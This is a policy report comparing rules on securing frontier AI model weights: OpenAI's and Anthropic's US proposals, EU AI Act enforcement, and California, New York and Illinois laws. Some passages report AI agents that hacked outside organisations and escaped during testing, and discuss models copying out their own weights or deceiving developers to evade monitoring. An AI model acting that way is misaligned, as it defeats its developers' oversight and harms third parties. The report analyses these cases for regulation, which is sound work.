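In June 2026, both companies asked the US Congress for binding rules. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reproduces and annotates OpenAI's blueprint of the same name. The blueprint's one-sentence security requirement is that companies should implement "cybersecurity and insider-threat protections to secure unreleased model weights". This is almost the same as the 2023 pledge, but it would be a legal duty. Making it enforceable in court would matter, but the sentence doesn't set a level of protection, identify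 an attacker to defend against or mention sabotage.

Other parts of OpenAI's blueprint would make the duty easier to check. Developers would have to report unauthorised access to sensitive weights. The most capable developers would undergo periodic technical assessments, with model security among the first subjects. The assessors would be private and certified by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body for testing AI models.

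CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release, but it could not stop a release. If it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. Khan points out that this arrangement binds companies least when the agency is most overloaded. OpenAI also wants federal law to displace state laws on the same frontier risks, and Khan worries that Congress could do this before CAISI had working methods and enough staff, leaving no functional replacement for the state rules.

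Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would require developers to maintain a security programme that covers weights, training and operating infrastructure, partners' access and internal development, and that withstands attacks by outsiders and insiders. Developers would have to test their defences through staged attacks, and tell a government agency what kinds of weakness they found and whether they had fixed them. They would describe the programme publicly in general terms and give the agency the details on request. They would also have to report any theft of weights or malicious change to them within 15 days, so the proposal covers integrity as well as confidentiality.

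Anthropic's proposal sets no penalty for poor security itself. It calls for civil penalties when a developer fails to carry out required evaluations, publish a safety framework or report incidents. Poor security is also not among the violations that would allow the agency to seek fines for deployment or a ban on new models. A developer that lied about its security could face penalties, but a legislature that copied the text would have to add a consequence for one that was honest about its poor security.

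Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "more serious and binding regulation of AI" in an essay published alongside the framework (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic was more protective of state laws than OpenAI was. It wanted Congress to displace them only if the federal regime was at least as rigorous as Anthropic's own proposal, and then only those that performed the same specific functions.

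By early November, Anthropic had turned these ideas into a draft bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, lists duties to test models, publish safety plans and reports, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Registered outside evaluators would review each developer and warn the department within 72 hours of an imminent risk. The summary mentions no duty to secure weights, but it is only a few paragraphs long, so the bill may still contain one. The June framework alone is not enough evidence to cite the bill as a security law.

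The draft is clearer about the limits on government. Only the Department of Commerce could block a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. That danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. According to Baker Botts, the bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

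### Should security be compulsory?

The usual argument for a legal requirement is that a developer whose model is stolen loses only its own investment, while other people may bear the rest of the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that someone who steals a model faces none of the reputational, legal or commercial pressures that encourage the developer to release it safely. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model already has good reason to protect it, but it will spend too little on protection if it weighs only its own losses.

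How far security falls short depends on how dangerous the models are, and people in the industry disagree about that. Cohere, which develops AI for businesses, leaves radiological and nuclear risks and self-replicating AI out of its safety framework because it considers the research on their likelihood immature and often lacking clear theories of harm. Someone who shares that view can accept that stolen weights hurt their owner and still see no reason for the state to intervene. The lack of confirmed thefts supports this position, but less than it would if victims reliably noticed and reported thefts.

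Cost is a stronger objection for small companies. Closing the gaps would take large investments in hardware, software, staff and buildings, and many of these costs are no lower for a small firm. Khan compares audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to join the frontier. Anthropic would exempt smaller firms by covering only developers that train models with more than 10^25 calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Under this proposal, a firm with $400 million in revenue and a $900 million research budget would have no security duty, even if its weights were as useful to a thief as a larger rival's.

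Binding rules also become outdated, because US agencies normally have to consult the public and give reasons before they change a regulation, while attackers can change their methods overnight. *AI Integrity* prefers voluntary standards partly because companies could fit them to their own risks, and the government could still use them as benchmarks when it buys AI systems. An outcome-based law avoids some of the problem by leaving the technical details to an agency. But the agency needs expert advice to keep revising its standards, and most of the experts work for the companies it regulates.

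Competitiveness is an argument both for and against binding standards. At a workshop that Schuett and colleagues held during their survey, participants named the race between developers as an obstacle to good practice and said that labs might give up profit for safety only if other labs did the same. A law solves the second problem among domestic rivals, because they all bear the cost, but not with foreign ones. Security rules differ from most safety rules here, since a country that fails to protect its best models may lose its lead to foreign competitors. Basic measures such as keeping weights off laptops are therefore hard to oppose on competitive grounds. Opponents of requiring an isolated network that slows every experiment have a serious case until the threat justifies the delay.

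Some opponents worry more about the regulator than about the cost. Anthropic itself proposes court review and other checks to keep an agency from having too much discretion. ARI replies, in effect, that governments intervene even without clear rules, so a statute would limit officials as well as companies. It cites June 2026, when the Trump administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's most capable models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6.

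### Where agreement ends

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that frontier developers should protect their model weights. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that in the US states the most demanding bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law.

The first disagreement is over how much security to require. OpenAI does not specify a level, and Anthropic wants security "scaled to the consequences of compromise", so someone would still have to decide what those consequences would be. NIST's catalogues of security controls offer more exact language. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* refers developers to them, and notes that RAND used one in defining SL3 and a stricter one in defining SL4. A law could already cite such a catalogue, but legislators would then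 have to state openly which attackers they expect companies to stop and which they don't.

People also disagree about who should set the required level of security. Under Anthropic's framework, the developer would design its own security programme and the agency would see the documents. OpenAI would have CAISI write standards for assessments in close cooperation with developers. ARI would let companies advise but insists that the government have the final say, because it thinks those who benefit from weak oversight shouldn't write the rules. It complains that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. Anthropic's framework, which would require a "robust" security programme, arguably comes close on paper.

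They also disagree about who should carry out inspections. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside auditors test companies' practices against standards and verify their security claims, with deep access to confidential information. OpenAI's certified assessors would fit this model. Anthropic would leave most testing of defences to the developers for now, and support trials of tests run by or with government agencies. ARI wants the government to do the inspections at first, because there is no private market of qualified inspectors yet. Khan also argues for government inspectors, because the United States has only about five frontier developers, few enough for officials to inspect themselves, and because companies would not be paying their own inspectors.

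Inspectors will need to see how a company protects its weights, and those details would also help a thief. Anthropic's framework therefore extends security duties to evaluators and others with privileged access to models. A small non-profit that examines a frontier model might then need defences it can't afford, which is another reason the state may end up doing some of this work.

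## The European Union's security duty and its first enforcement

The EU AI Act's security duty for frontier AI is a single clause, Article 55(1)(d), which requires providers of the most capable models to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, but nobody could punish a breach until 2 August 2026, when the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained enforcement powers. The Commission first used them about three weeks later.

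### Whom Article 55 binds

The duty falls on the provider, the company that develops a general-purpose AI model (or commissions one) and places it on the EU market under its own name. It applies only to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold if it has comparable capabilities or impact. A developer in California or China has the same duty as one in France once it offers such a model in the EU.

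Article 55 doesn't bind a cloud company that only rents out servers, because such a company is not a provider. Unlike the fictional Norland Act, the article explicitly covers physical infrastructure, and the developer remains responsible for that infrastructure even when someone else owns the building.

The Act does not define "adequate". Recital 115, part of the explanatory preamble, mentions leaks, unauthorised release, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and theft, and suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets. Recitals help courts interpret the binding articles but impose no duties. This one doesn't mention sabotage, but cybersecurity normally includes protection against tampering, so the duty probably covers sabotage too. Because the recital mentions algorithms, the Commission also has some basis for asking how a company protects its research insights.

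A model with systemic risk stays in that category even if it is released under an open licence. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the Act's exemptions for open-source models cover some of the documentation requirements and don't extend to models with systemic risk. Until the provider publishes the weights, it must protect them like any other developer.

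Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the news site EUbusiness. This extension matters less every month because companies replace their models so quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, launched on 7 August 2025 and does not qualify. Old and new models may also share servers and staff, in which case securing the new ones also protects many of the old ones.

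### The security commitments in the Code of Practice

The word "adequate" is too vague to give engineers much to work from. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, supplies the detail. It has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last deals with Article 55.

A company that signs this chapter must first set a security goal that states which attackers its defences are meant to stop. The goal must cover non-state outsiders, insiders, and "other expected threat actors", and take account of the model's current and likely future capabilities. The third draft of the Code, from March 2025, required at least RAND's SL3 or an equivalent. The final version dropped RAND's scale, but the attackers it names are still roughly those of SL3.

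A company therefore has to defend against foreign intelligence services only if it expects them to be a threat. A leading developer could hardly claim not to expect this. It could still limit its security goal to defending against the cheaper, untargeted operations that states run, as Anthropic did in its ASL-3 standard, and then argue that it had met the Code.

The Code's main security measures are:

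- **General security:** login with a second proof of identity, prompt software updates, and protection against malicious emails and removable drives
- **Stored weights:** a register of every device and location that holds them, encryption, alerts when someone copies them to an unmanaged device, and restricted access to data centres, with regular inspections for intruders and unauthorised equipment
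- **Access to weights:** permission only for the people and software that need it, a review at least every six months, and methods such as limits on the rate of output
- **Insiders:** background checks, staff training, confined environments that make it harder for a model to copy itself out, and checks of training data for tampering
- **Testing:** staged attacks, monitoring for intrusions, and independent reviews where a company lacks the expertise to review itself

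Much of this resembles RAND's first three levels. The checks of training data go further and address sabotage. The limits on output follow the same idea as the cap on an SL5 enclave, but the Code doesn't set a figure or require the limit to be in hardware. It also lists confidential computing, but only "as appropriate".

Companies may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and they may phase measures in as a model becomes more capable. This is sensible for firms with unusual systems, and it spares them measures that wouldn't improve their security. But it makes a breach harder to prove, because an official who finds that a company has skipped a measure must still show that its substitute doesn't achieve the same objective.

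A larger gap in the Code is its exemption for any model that is less capable than some model whose weights anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief would gain little from stealing such a model. But a model that is weaker overall can still be better at a dangerous task such as hacking. The exemption also covers more models as downloadable ones improve. Article 55 contains no such exemption, so the Commission could still demand adequate protection for these models, though that would go beyond what the Code requires.

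Signatories must describe their security in documents for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They must also send a first report within five days of learning that a model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of its weights or the model copying them out itself.

Signing the Code is voluntary. It gives a company a recognised way to show that it meets Article 55, but does not guarantee compliance. A company that refuses to sign has the same legal duty and must show by other adequate means that it complies. In guidelines of July 2025, the Commission warned that such companies might face more requests for information. The Commission must also take Code commitments into account when it sets a fine.

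OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so its security commitments are the same as theirs. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, because it thought the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no major Chinese developer.

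### What the Commission can do

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical compliance dialogues with providers as the AI Office's "first tool of choice". The office held these dialogues during the year before enforcement began and said it would continue or even intensify them afterwards. If they aren't enough, it can use formal powers, which become steadily more intrusive.

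The Commission can start by requesting the documents that the Act obliges a provider to keep and any other information needed to assess compliance. For weight security, that could include the results of staged attacks or the list of people with access. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

If the documents are insufficient, or the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model. Under an implementing regulation in force since 10 August 2026 (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, 2026), the Commission can demand access to the source code, the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. It can ask for every level of access that employees have, and more. It can also appoint independent experts to conduct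 the evaluation.

Access to the hosting infrastructure would let evaluators examine some of what Article 55 protects, but it would also make them a target for thieves. The Commission may tell a provider to switch off logging that would record what the Commission's evaluators do, although companies rely on logs to detect intruders. The regulation requires the Commission to consider an expert's security arrangements before appointing the expert, but it sets no minimum security level.

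None of this gives the AI Office a right to enter a data centre. According to a law-firm note on Mondaq, the Office can inspect premises and interview people when it supervises certain AI systems, such as products that a developer builds on its own model, but it has no equivalent powers over the models themselves.

Under the Act, the Commission can also require a provider to mitigate a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about that risk. For instance, the Commission could order the provider to reduce the number of staff who can copy the weights. If the provider offers its own commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

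If that would not be enough, the Commission can make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market. Removing a model from sale doesn't bring back a stolen copy, but the threat of losing European customers gives providers a reason to improve security. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, on preliminary evidence of a breach, even before it opens formal proceedings.

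The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaches Article 55, ignores a request, refuses access or disobeys an order. The fine can reach 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk up to €600 million.

Before fining a provider, the Commission has to send it preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a written reply and give access to the file if the provider asks. The Commission has five years to impose a penalty, so the lack of a fine after four months does not indicate leniency.

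### The requests of August 2026

The Commission sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mondaq's note gives 29 August, but that can't be right, because Borak (2026) reported on 26 August that a Commission spokesman had already confirmed the requests. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post about the enforcement effort by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, on the weekend of 29 and 30 August (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

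One group of requests concerned safety and security, and another concerned copyright and training data. In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know whether developers had good cybersecurity and protected the physical infrastructure of their models and, above all, how they prevented people or AI from stealing a model. Most older security rules assume a human attacker. The Commission also asked what access outside evaluators get, what companies do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

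News reports disagree about the number of recipients. Euractiv and Mondaq report more than 30 for the copyright requests alone, while the Commission told reporters on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies in all. Virkkunen later gave figures of about 10 companies for security and about 20 for copyright in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, which roughly matches the Commission's total. The security requests went to companies with the most advanced models. Some providers received none because, she told Euractiv, the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

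The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which made it unclear whether companies had to answer. In some areas of EU law, a company may decline to answer a simple request but must not give a false answer, and only a formal decision compels a reply. According to Mondaq, the AI Act makes this distinction for AI systems that the AI Office supervises under Article 75. Requests to model providers come under Article 91. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 91* does not make this distinction and states that the provider "shall supply the information requested".

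Companies therefore had to answer, despite what the title suggested. The Commission may still choose not to fine a company immediately for failing to respond. Euractiv reported that it can send a second request, and that a company that ignores this one too risks a fine. Article 91 does not require the Commission to send a second request before imposing a fine.

### What has followed

At first the Commission refused to name any recipients. Virkkunen later confirmed to TVN24 that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and companies from China. In mid-September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission was building its own secure test environments to examine the most advanced models. By 11 October, according to Arab48, officials were reviewing the companies' replies.

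Virkkunen met the Scientific Panel, the independent experts who advise the Commission's AI Office, on 9 October. They warned her that leading companies were investing in ever more powerful models with inadequate cybersecurity and safety practices, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a blog post summarising Euronews reporting. The criticism was serious but general, and the panel didn't accuse any company of breaking the law.

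Days later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations in the summer. Virkkunen was probably referring to the August letters rather than a second round of enforcement, because the topics she listed in a speech in Dublin (security, external evaluation and monitoring of use) match those of August. "Investigating" is a loose description, because a request for information comes before any decision to open formal proceedings.

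By early December, the Commission had announced no formal proceedings, finding of a breach or fine under Article 55, and it had not published the companies' answers. The requests show that it is willing to ask about weight security, but not yet what level of protection it will accept, which will largely determine what "adequate" means.

### Models under test or in internal use

The summer's incidents happened during testing, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act applied. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model before its provider places it on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such work. He thought it a stretch to say that a company had put an escaped agent into service.

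An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a different view, saying that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. That had happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. Euronews reported that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The wording of the exemption favours Scannell. As Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* notes, the exemption doesn't cover tests under real-world conditions, but the Act defines these as tests run outside the laboratory to gather data, which hardly describes an accidental escape. The Commission has a better argument in the rest of the Act, which imposes some duties before release. For example, a provider must notify the Commission as soon as it knows that a model it is developing will cross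 the threshold. It would be strange if the Act required companies to report a dangerous model but let them store it carelessly.

Internal use raises a related problem, because a company can use a finished model for years without selling it. Under Recital 97, the duties should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights, but models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A developer and the Commission could therefore both cite the recital in a dispute over a systemic-risk model used only internally. The Commission's guidelines also treat a model as being on the market if the company's internal use of it is essential for serving customers, which might include a model that writes much of a product's code.

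The difference matters most for weight security when a thief takes a finished but unreleased model. On Scannell's reading, the developer had no duty under the Act to protect it, while on the official's, the Commission could perhaps act once someone used the stolen copy in the EU, which would be too late to prevent the theft. The Code commits its signatories to protect unreleased weights throughout a model's life, but it is doubtful whether the Commission could fine a company for breaking that commitment if the Act didn't apply.

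The gap is often smaller in practice, because a developer that keeps released and unreleased models on the same servers has to secure those servers anyway. The gap is widest for a company that keeps its best model on a separate network for its own research, which is the arrangement the SL5 task force expects for the models most worth stealing.

### EU rules for data centres

The NIS2 Directive of 2022, a more general law, covers some of the companies that Article 55 leaves out. It sets cybersecurity rules for important sectors and applies to cloud companies and businesses that sell data-centre services. These companies must take appropriate and proportionate measures to protect their systems, including the physical environment and the supply chain. They must warn the authorities of a significant incident within 24 hours and report in more detail within 72. A Commission regulation of October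 2024 adds technical requirements, including those on access control, staff checks and physical security.

National authorities enforce NIS2 and can inspect the sites of the largest operators, a power the Commission lacks over AI models. Maximum fines for these operators must be at least €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under the two laws, the developer of a frontier model in a rented European data centre answers to the Commission for the model and its infrastructure, and the data centre's operator answers to a national authority for its own systems.

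NIS2 was not written for frontier AI, however, and doesn't mention model weights. A server hall that holds them needs no more protection than one that holds a retailer's database, unless the operator recognises the greater risk. The directive's data-centre category excludes facilities that a company runs only for its own use, which could include a developer's private training site. The directive also offers little protection for weights stored in Texas, even when the developer sells access to the model in Europe. Member states had to write the directive into national law by October 2024, but many missed the deadline.

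### Answers to the six questions

The EU has a binding security duty, and companies have had to answer questions about it. The required level of protection is still unclear.

| Question | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Is the rule in force? | Yes, since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026. Models from before August 2025 have until August 2027. |
| Whom and what does it cover? | Providers that offer models with systemic risk in the EU, for both the model and its physical infrastructure. Companies that only host models fall under NIS2 at most. Coverage of unreleased models is in dispute. |
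| Does it require protection, or only disclosure? | Protection. The Code adds duties to report on it. |
| Against which attacker? | The Act names none. The Code names non-state outsiders and insiders, and leaves each signatory to decide whether it expects states. |
| Who checks? | The AI Office, through documents and, if necessary, evaluations. It has no routine inspections and no right to enter the sites that hold models. |
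| Has a breach had consequences? | None that the Commission has announced. About ten companies have had to explain their security. |

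## California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest frontier AI developers to publish a framework describing how they secure their model weights, and to follow it. Each company decides how much protection to promise, whereas the EU's Article 55 requires an "adequate" level.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a "core regulatory template" common to the three states, and long passages are indeed identical. These are the main differences:

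| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account of security | How the developer "approaches" it | "In detail", how the developer "handles" it | How the developer "approaches" it |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
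| Compulsory independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |

Only California's law is in force. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The amendment completely replaced the original rules, so older summaries may describe duties that no longer exist. The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

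Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in early July 2026. The law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework duty, which contains all its provisions on weight security, doesn't start until 1 January 2028.

### Developers and models covered

All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training such a model, even if it never sells the model. The states have therefore largely avoided the EU's dispute over models in testing or internal use.

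The framework duty applies only to large frontier developers, meaning those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Because affiliates count, a large corporation can't avoid the duty by moving its AI laboratory into a small subsidiary. A start-up with revenue below the threshold is exempt, even if it has raised billions from investors. Smaller frontier developers must still report serious incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but the penalty clauses apply only to large ones.

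None of the laws imposes duties on a company that only hosts someone else's model. New York also limits its law to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state. That probably includes any model on general sale in the United States.

### What the laws say about weights

The frameworks must cover ten topics, from testing for dangerous capabilities to internal governance. The seventh is how the developer protects "unreleased model weights" against "unauthorized modification or transfer", whether the people responsible are "internal or external parties". This topic is the same in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the Californian law, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

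The wording covers theft ("transfer"), sabotage ("modification") and dishonest employees ("internal" parties). It doesn't cover an employee who misuses a model without copying or changing it, or the theft of research insights. The laws don't mention data centres, but a company could hardly describe how it secures its weights without explaining how it controls access to the servers. They also don't specify a type of attacker, so "external parties" could mean anyone from a teenage hacker to a foreign intelligence service.

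None of the laws defines "unreleased", so it is unclear whether the term covers the weights of a model when a company sells access to the model over the internet but keeps the weights. It probably does, because the laws refer to unreleased weights, not to the weights of unreleased models. The other reading would exclude most of the valuable models now in use, but a developer that wanted to disclose less could still argue for it.

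New York requires an account "in detail", which gives its regulator a better argument against a framework that devotes two vague sentences to security. California has not settled how much detail it expects. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, lists this among the choices the state faces as it begins to implement SB 53.

The public may see little of this detail, because all three laws let a developer black out passages to protect its cybersecurity or trade secrets. The developer must explain what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. The exception is reasonable, but it means outside readers can't compare companies' security closely.

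### Protection or publication

The case for reading these laws as security laws rests on their requirement that a large developer "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. A law about publication alone would need only "write" and "publish". The laws also define a framework as a set of protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, including risks that arise from storing a model. A company that published a page saying it did nothing to protect its weights would probably not have a framework under that definition.

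Yet the laws don't require these practices to meet any minimum, or to be adequate, reasonable or proportionate to the danger. Developers must describe how they approach incorporating national and international standards, but no particular standard is binding. California's legislature acknowledged this in SB 53, writing that it intended "to create more transparency" and that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care.

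Companies must publish a framework, and they break the law if they don't follow it. This goes further than a law that only requires publication. But the state hasn't set the level of protection, so the requirement is not a security standard in the usual sense.

Some sources describe Illinois's law in more ambitious terms. Its sponsor, State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, spoke of "putting responsible safeguards in place" in the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) lists the law under "cybersecurity regulation". By contrast, Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes a duty to disclose safety practices and report incidents.

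The text of the Illinois law mostly supports Morrison Foerster. It covers the same ten topics as California's, in the same order, and doesn't require the safeguards to be good enough. Cybersecurity is only one of the ten topics, which is weak support for the tracker's label. Edly-Allen's phrase is fair if it means that companies must put in place the safeguards they have described, but not if it means that Illinois has decided which safeguards are responsible. The yearly audits don't change this, because the auditor checks the company against the law and the company's own framework.

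### When a promise becomes enforceable

Suppose that one developer promises in its framework that two people will approve every copy of its weights, while another promises "appropriate safeguards against unauthorised access". At each company, an engineer with the right password then copies a model to a new server without anyone else's approval. The first company has broken its framework, and the attorney general can sue. The second can argue that a password is an appropriate safeguard, and the attorney general would have to persuade a judge that it isn't.

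Although the two companies were equally careless, the one that made the clearer promise faces greater legal risk. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a developer to make few promises and word them vaguely. Many frameworks were already vague before these laws.

Developers also face some pressure to promise more than the minimum. An attorney general could argue that a framework with almost no content is not "compliant", and failing to publish a compliant framework is itself a violation. A developer that wants to win government contracts or reassure nervous corporate clients also has reason to go further. How strong these pressures are will only become clear after companies have been subject to the laws for a few years.

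A developer can also change its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change. The laws don't require the justification to be convincing. During those 30 days, the published framework may differ from the one staff follow, and a court might have to decide which one bound the company.

A large developer commits a separate violation if it makes a materially misleading statement about whether it follows its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This matters for security because outsiders can rarely check such claims. A company that claimed to have encrypted all its weights, knowing that several copies were unencrypted, could be liable even if nobody had stolen them.

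The penalties are small next to the EU's. California can fine a developer at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2 percent of revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine is about 600 times as high. The total could rise if a court treated each mishandled copy of a model as a separate violation, but SB 53 doesn't explain how to count violations. New York and Illinois triple the maximum for repeat violations, which is still modest for a frontier developer. Bad publicity and the cost of a lawsuit probably deter developers more than the fine does.

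### Stolen weights and incident reports

All three laws count unauthorised access to model weights, or their modification or removal, as a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A developer therefore has no duty under these laws to report the theft of even its best model if no one is hurt as a result. If someone is hurt, the developer may not know that the stolen copy was involved.

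Because of this condition, the statute does not make every break-in reportable. Readers of summaries can easily miss this. National Law Review, for example, lists "unauthorized access to a model's core programming" as a reportable incident, which a quick reader could take to include any break-in.

A developer is more likely to have to report a model's escape than a theft by a person. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, the developer must report it even if nobody is hurt, provided that the behaviour shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and didn't occur in a test designed to provoke it. A developer might therefore have to report a model that used deception to evade monitoring and copy out its own weights, but not an employee who stole the same weights.

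Where the reporting duty applies, California allows 15 days from discovery. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) contrasts this with the 72 hours that Illinois and New York allow once a developer has good reason to believe an incident has happened. All three states require a warning to the appropriate authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A shorter deadline does little for weight theft, though, because most thefts aren't covered. The EU's Code of Practice and Anthropic's proposal to Congress both treat the theft itself as reportable.

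### Who checks in California

California splits oversight between the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general. The office receives and reviews incident reports from developers and the public. Large developers also send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties.

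SB 53 gives neither of them the power to inspect a server room, stage an attack or demand a developer's security records on a regular schedule. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call the law's approach "trust but verify" because it trusts companies to design their own risk management and lets the government check their claims. On weight security, the law relies much more on trust than on verification. The Carnegie researchers accept part of this criticism. They regard SB 53 as a first step and want California to strengthen its evaluation system and make sure that the state receives enough information on serious incidents.

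Their report should carry weight, but some of its contributors now have ties to organizations it discusses. The report discloses that one member of the writing group has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI. The first move also suggests that the office is hiring people who know the subject, which it will need.

Employees may be the attorney general's best source of information about violations. SB 53 protects staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation of the law, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel for complaints. These protections use a broader definition of an incident, which includes unauthorised access to weights that causes damage to or loss of property. An engineer who guards weights should therefore qualify for protection, and would be well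 placed to notice if the company ignored its framework.

The Department of Technology must also recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers, which determine whom the law covers. The department can't change the definitions itself, so the legislature would have to do so.

### New York's office and Illinois's auditors

New York is creating an office for the RAISE Act inside its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Large developers will pay for the office through a shared charge. They must also file a statement naming their owners and contact people, or face a penalty of $1,000 a day. These statements do not cover security.

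More importantly, the office may adopt regulations to implement the law and consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as having developers send their frameworks directly to the office. It could probably specify what an account "in detail" must contain, such as which attackers a company expects its defences to stop. That would answer one of the main questions the three laws leave open. A rule requiring every developer to reach SL3 would be much harder to defend, because the law sets no minimum level of protection. As in the other two states, only the attorney general can sue when a developer breaks its framework.

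Illinois assigns government oversight to its emergency management agency and its attorney general. From 2028, it also requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent audit requirement in California or New York.

The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework section of the law. That section requires the developer to follow its own framework, so the audit should cover the developer's promises about model weights. If the developer has promised two-person approval, the auditor can ask for the approval records. The audit report must describe any material departures, recommend improvements and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible have enough authority.

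A developer with weak security could still pass the audit if it had not promised anything stronger. The law requires the auditor to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, but not to try to break into the company's systems. Those standards are well established for company accounts but not for the custody of model weights, so auditors will have to work out much of the method themselves. ARI has also argued that there is no private market of qualified inspectors yet.

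The developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result, but an auditor who wants to be hired again next year has some reason to be lenient. The auditor must have all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies.

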